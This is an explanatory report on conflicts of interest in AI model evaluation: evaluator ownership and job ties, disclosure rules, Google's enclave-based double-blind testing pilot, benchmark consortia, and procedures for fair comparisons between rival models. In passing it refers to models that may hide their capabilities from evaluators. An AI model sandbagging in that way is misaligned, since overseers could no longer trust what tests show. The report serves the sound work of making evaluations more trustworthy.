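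Disclosing the size of the stake would help, but that size can change without anyone selling a share. Suppose an investor owns 3% of a company, which then raises money twice by issuing new shares, each time equal to a fifth of the enlarged total. The investor's holding falls to 1.9% (3% × 0.8 × 0.8), which takes it from above OSHA's limit to below it. An evaluator should therefore date any percentage it discloses, and say whether the investor has a board seat, a veto or a right to confidential information.

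If Anthropic has a small stake and no such rights, I would be wrong to treat Goodfire like Scale: the sensible result is disclosure.

### When an evaluator is looking for a job

While Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites the disclosures in METR's report. AEF-1's checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", and METR accurately answered no. The question was too narrow because it didn't cover staff who were negotiating a job with the provider.

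The prospect of a job can influence an evaluator more than a fee. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and hopes for a job at the developer that pays four times as much. If a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer from 50% to 40%, writing it costs the evaluator $60,000 a year in expected pay (0.1 × $600,000). A rule against bonuses for favorable findings would not remove this incentive, because nobody has promised the evaluator anything.

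In this case, it isn't clear which finding Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors might like that, but regulators might not, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. The job talks give readers a reason to ask how much influence the person involved had over the estimate, but they don't show that it was wrong.

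The professional code for US accountants requires an accountant who is discussing a job with an audit client to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks end. METR could adopt the same rule, although losing one person would hurt its six-member team at Anthropic more than a large accounting firm.

The four sets of rules treat the two cases differently:

| Rule | A rival owns part of the evaluator | A staff member is in job talks with the company under test |
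|---|---|---|
| OSHA's test for laboratories | Presumed improper above 2%; the laboratory can rebut this or accept conditions | Not on the list of examples, which is not exhaustive |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Not Type A if the rival can influence the result | The inspector must eliminate or minimize the threat |
| AEF-1 | Disclose the stake | Disclose relevant conflicts, but the checklist asks only about current jobs |
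| The Forum's letter | Ineligible if the rival "owns or governs" it | Disclose and mitigate |

Past work for a company raises a similar problem. Bak-Coleman describes one researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and another who had advised OpenAI before co-writing a Transluce report on an OpenAI model. AEF-1's question about simultaneous work covers neither case. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

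### What strict separation would cost

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

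The last objection is the strongest, because it would apply to even the most scrupulous evaluator. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and the company decides whether to renew that access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related complaint, that outside assessments of AI rely on vendors the companies have selected. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Gujarat pollution trial gives this idea some support, since auditors there reported more honestly when factories could no longer choose or pay them.

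The comparison with accountants is less convincing for personal ties. The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed accountants, so a firm can usually replace one who knows the client too well. Far fewer people can judge whether an advanced model is hiding what it can do, and many of them learned to do this at the companies that build such models.

A ban on ties to competitors worsens the shortage of evaluators. Suppose 300 people could lead an assessment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each recently employed a different 60 of them. If a rule excluded only people who had worked for the company being tested, 240 would remain for each assessment. Extending the rule to competitors would exclude the same 180 people from every assessment and leave 120. Some of the 120 would have other ties, such as shares, a spouse at a developer or a grant from a developer's employee.

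Rules should be strictest about ownership and control, because banning those ties would exclude the least expertise. Goodfire could have raised the same money from an investor that doesn't build AI models, and its scientists would have known just as much. But banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude people whose knowledge is hard to replace.

Donations from AI company employees are a borderline case. Transluce would have to replace 38% of its revenue if it refused money from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people who care enough about AI to fund evaluators earned their money in the industry. A central fund could help, but until one exists, banning these donations might leave fewer evaluators, each more dependent on its remaining donors.

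OSHA and the heart associations offer a way to keep people with useful experience. Former employees can explain a developer's systems, help design tests and check the results for mistakes, while colleagues without ties to the developer draw the conclusions. A team of six might need only two or three people who meet the strictest standard. Those people would have to know enough to overrule the others, since an inexperienced decision-maker might sign whatever the former employees wrote.

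### Questions that settle an evaluator's status

In these questions, "developer" means the company whose model is being tested or any of its competitors. The 2% limit comes from OSHA and the four-year period from PNAS, but somewhat different values would also be reasonable.

1. **Does the evaluator build a competing model, or does a developer control it?** If so, disqualify it as an independent evaluator, however good its staff are.
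2. **Does a developer, or a major owner of one, hold more than 2% of the evaluator?** Disqualify it unless it can publish convincing evidence that the shareholder has no influence over the result. Below 2%, it should disclose the stake and any special rights.
3. **Does any payment or future work depend on what the evaluator finds?** If so, disqualify it.
4. **Would the evaluator have to cut staff if it lost the money from one developer, or from one donor with a large stake in a developer?** If so, disqualify it from testing that developer and its competitors.
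5. **Is anyone on the team discussing a job with a developer?** That person should leave the assessment until the talks end. The evaluator can continue, but should disclose what happened and what the person had worked on.
6. **Does anyone who decides the conclusions own shares in a developer, or has anyone among them worked for one in the past four years?** Someone else should make the decision. The person can still contribute, and the evaluator should disclose the tie.
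7. **Does the evaluator have any other tie, such as donations, free access, a shared office or close relatives at a developer?** It should disclose the tie, with amounts and dates where they apply.

An evaluator that can answer no to all seven is clear.

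## Safeguards when the evaluator still has a stake

AI companies will keep testing their rivals' models, and customers will keep reading the results. Several safeguards leave a company less room to bias those results, but each covers only some of the five points: the test itself, access to the models, how the test is run, grading and publication.

### Google's enclave pilot

A company that tests a rival's model through an API reveals its test questions to the rival, while testing in private would require access to the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other has good reason to hide.

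In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in which the developer and the evaluator kept their secrets from each other (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The nonprofit AVERI ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

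The model ran in a secure enclave, whose chips encrypt everything held in memory. The chip makes a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the owner of the machine can't read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
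2. One of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both use attestation, a cryptographic proof, to check what software the enclave is running.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or test for the other to practice on.
5. Both upload their real files.
6. Each reads the other's code, apart from any parts the other has blacked out, and approves it.
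7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on.

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can then use the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

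The evaluator then verifies the signature, confirms that the report contains a random number the evaluator has just sent (so the report can't be an old one), and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If all three checks pass, it sends its prompts over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

Without a further check, the blacked-out code could copy the prompts and send them to the developer. The design therefore allows this code to call only functions from an approved list, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers, and none of those functions can send data out of the enclave.

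The pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders also can't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, which makes its hash harder to interpret.

The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them. That is less reassuring here because the cloud provider was also the company under test and had an interest in the result. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies. A later test could use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, since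 neither company has much reason to help Google cheat.

Stella Biderman, who heads the research nonprofit EleutherAI, objected that the evaluators knew whose model they were testing. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't affect the result. In Google's pilot, "double-blind" meant only that each side hid its property from the other. AVERI's staff knew that the answers they read and graded came from Gemini.

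Biderman's point matters even more if the evaluator is a competitor. If OpenAI tested Gemini in an enclave, it would still choose the tasks, grade answers it knew to be a rival's and decide what to publish. The evaluator could still blind the graders in an enclave by giving several developers' models the same test and showing the graders the answers in random order without names.

An enclave also doesn't stop a company from training its own model on its own test. If OpenAI wrote the questions and used an enclave to hide them from Google, only OpenAI could train its models on them. For a comparison between competitors, a third party should write the questions and hide them from both companies, as MLCommons did in the AVERI test, which used prompts that no model had processed before.

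A developer worried about copying would also have to decide whether to let the model's answers leave the enclave, because a competitor could train on them even without seeing the weights. The enclave could run a model judge and release only the scores, but then nobody could check the grading by reading the answers.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that a developer could submit one version of a model for evaluation and sell another. Attestation could help if the developer published a hash of the weights it had submitted. Customers would still need similar proof from the commercial service to tell whether they were getting the same model.

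The method isn't yet practical for the largest models. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the pilot, said the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before anyone used it on frontier models. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, estimate that the method adds less than 5% to the computing required, and say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. Still, the pilot was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

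### How computer makers check one another

For decades, computer makers have compared their products through consortia of rival companies. The members agree on a benchmark, test their own machines and examine one another's results. No company has to run a rival's product, so none can handicap it with a bad set-up.

One test from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), founded in 1988, times ten programs that do work such as compressing files and playing chess. The result depends partly on the compiler, which turns a program's source code into processor instructions. Intel makes both processors and a compiler.

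SPEC found that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to optimize one of the benchmark's ten programs. SPEC's rules allow optimizations only if they're useful more widely. SPEC (2023) attached its ruling to a result from the server maker xFusion, which had used the compiler, and refused to publish further results that relied on the optimization. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that over 2,600 results were affected.

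The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten programs' scores, so a trick that made one program 50% faster would raise the overall score by only about 4% (1.5^(1/10) = 1.041). ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* also estimates a single-digit percentage gain. A difference of a few percent can still determine which of two similar servers a customer buys.

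The ruling shows that a consortium can act against a powerful member, but it came late. ServeTheHome points out that SPEC added the notes only after Intel had removed the optimization and launched its next processors, so many customers had presumably already bought servers based on the old scores.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), founded in 1988, compares database systems. Before publishing a TPC result, a vendor must have it checked by an auditor certified by the council and disclose the full configuration and price. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result. In 2009 the council fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising that its system was faster than IBM's before submitting a result to support the claim. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but the finding was public. Because the vendor pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest in addition to the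 competitors' own, though rivals can catch what a lenient auditor misses.

MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Its maintainer, MLCommons, gives competitors a formal role in checking results. Under rules from about 2024, every company that submits a result gets a seat on the review committee. Members have a week to file objections to one another's entries, and the companies that submitted those entries then respond. If the committee can't reach agreement, it votes, with one vote per company. A random number generator breaks a tie if nobody else is available to do so.

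In MLPerf, companies may vote on complaints about their own entries. The committee "operates on balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", on the theory that the other competitors will prevent abuse. This works best when the members' interests differ, but many entries come from server makers that sell machines with Nvidia chips. The rules give a parent company and its subsidiaries one vote between them, while a supplier and its customers vote separately. A company with many customers on the committee could therefore have more allies there than a newcomer.

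MLPerf avoids one of CursorBench's problems because its schedule lets everyone know what the next test will contain. The benchmark's code is complete 16 weeks before the deadline, and even bug fixes stop four weeks before it. But the schedule also allows selective publication. Submitters get a summary of everyone's results on the day of the deadline and can withdraw their own until nearly three weeks later. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so buyers may never learn that a company withdrew a result after seeing that it had lost.

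A consortium that evaluates AI models would also need to keep its test questions from the developers. Chip makers can see MLPerf's tasks in advance, and the committee can inspect their code for tricks. If AI developers saw the questions in advance, their models could learn the answers, and nobody could detect that by reading code. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the members of the working group behind AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The working groups defined the hazards and what counts as a violation, but outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly with the members.

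AILuminate also reports broad grades instead of exact scores. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports that, in the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned "Very Good" while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned "Good". These grades hide small differences, so they are less useful for choosing between two close models, but they also give a developer no reason to dispute a fraction of a point.

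Consortia are a good safeguard when tests are chosen, run and graded, but a weaker one when results are published. They can still favor their members over outsiders, as the airlines that jointly owned the Apollo reservation system did. Members that meet every few months may also go easy on one another, as may companies that regularly test each other's models.

### Procedures a single company can adopt

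A company can commit to a protocol before it runs any tests. The protocol should specify the tests, every setting that could change a score, and which results the company will publish. If the company wants to keep the details private for a while, it can publish a hash of the document, so that anyone can check the full version against it once that is released.

Registering the evaluation protocol in advance limits what the company can change after seeing the scores, but the company could have run several comparisons in secret first and registered one it won. It can largely rule this out by using tasks that don't exist yet, such as software bugs that users report in the month after it publishes the protocol.

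The company should also explain what the test is meant to measure, even if it keeps the questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but making the design public, including evidence that the scores reflect the intended skill. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher guards the questions but releases studies of how well scores predict college grades. With a public design, a rival could object if a test of "programming" covered mostly one company's code. The test owner's training staff could still see the questions, however.

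Model judges may score models from their own family too highly. The company can limit this by grading with a panel of judges from families outside the comparison. That can be difficult when it compares Claude, GPT and Gemini, because the remaining judges are weaker and may miss mistakes in a strong model's answer. Human experts should therefore grade a sample as well.

Letting the rival choose its own settings protects it from a careless or hostile set-up. The evaluator can send the rival its test harness and a few practice tasks, ask for corrections, and withhold the real tasks until the runs begin. Before publication, the evaluator should give the rival the results and about two weeks to reply, then publish the reply in full, but it shouldn't give the rival a veto. If the rival declines to take part, the evaluator can say so and use the settings in the rival's public documentation.

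Transcripts let readers check the grading and notice faults such as a tool that crashed. Releasing all of them would make a private test unfit for reuse and might give other developers material to train on. A random sample is often enough, as long as someone outside the company picks it. If an outsider reads 100 transcripts and finds no grading errors, the true error rate is probably below 3% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 3/*n*). The outsider can also rerun some of the tasks to check that they were run properly, but neither check would reveal a biased choice of tasks.

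The most lasting safeguard is to hand the benchmark over to an outside body. Google, Baidu and several universities helped start the MLPerf benchmark in 2018, and MLCommons took it over in 2020. Google still competes in it, but under rules it can't change alone. Anthropic has also handed over Petri, its program for probing models, to an outside body. OpenAI, by contrast, brought a testing tool under its own control when it bought Promptfoo.

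Transferring a benchmark to a new owner helps only if that owner controls future versions, the private questions and the default judge. It would do little if the old owner remained the only funder or its employees still approved every change. The new owner should also write fresh questions, because the old owner's staff have already seen the existing ones.

### An example: one developer and two rivals

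Suppose a developer wants to show customers how its new model compares with two rivals' at repairing software and explaining the repair. It could follow common practice, as described in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026). For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google ran its own model and took other models' scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from the test's default harness. Where it could, it reported Claude and GPT at their maximum reasoning settings. These choices are fair, but on SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran Gemini in an internal version of its own Antigravity harness, which makes that result harder for outsiders to reproduce.

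A more careful comparison might look like this. The prices are rough assumptions.

| Point | Safeguard | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An outside firm writes 200 new tasks at $500 each and hides them from the developer's staff until the runs are over | $100,000 |
| Access | The developer reaches all three models through their public APIs, its own included, and gets the rivals' written permission | $10,000 in legal work |
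| Running | Each rival chooses its settings; every model attempts each task three times in its developer's harness and three times in a neutral one (3,600 runs at $5) | $18,000 |
| Grading | Programs test the repairs; three judges from other families grade every explanation ($540), and two people check 200 of them ($10,000) | $10,540 |
| Publication | The developer registers the protocol, prints the rivals' replies and pays an outside group to rerun 50 random tasks once for each model and harness | $16,500 |

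The total is about $155,000, nearly two-thirds of it for new tasks. Using an existing outside test would cut the cost to about $55,000, but the models might have seen its tasks in training. Registering the protocol, asking the rivals for their settings and choosing unrelated judges are among the best safeguards and take only a few days of staff time, so a tight budget doesn't justify skipping them.

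The table doesn't include an enclave, which would keep the tasks secret but require both rivals to put their weights in it and let others review their code. That is hard to justify for $100,000 worth of questions. Without an enclave, the tasks will reach the rivals' servers, so the outside firm should retire those tasks afterward. An enclave would make more sense for a government test of whether models can help build weapons, where the questions themselves may be dangerous.

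Even this comparison couldn't show which of two closely matched models is better. If each model solves about 60% of the tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 percentage points with one attempt per task. Repeated attempts narrow it somewhat. Cutting the margin to 4 points by adding tasks would require about 576 tasks in total, at a cost of $288,000. The developer should decide beforehand not to advertise a lead smaller than its test can detect.

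An AI company whose model loses the comparison could decide not to publish the results. To prevent that, it can have an outside group hold the results and release them on a date named in the protocol, whichever model wins.
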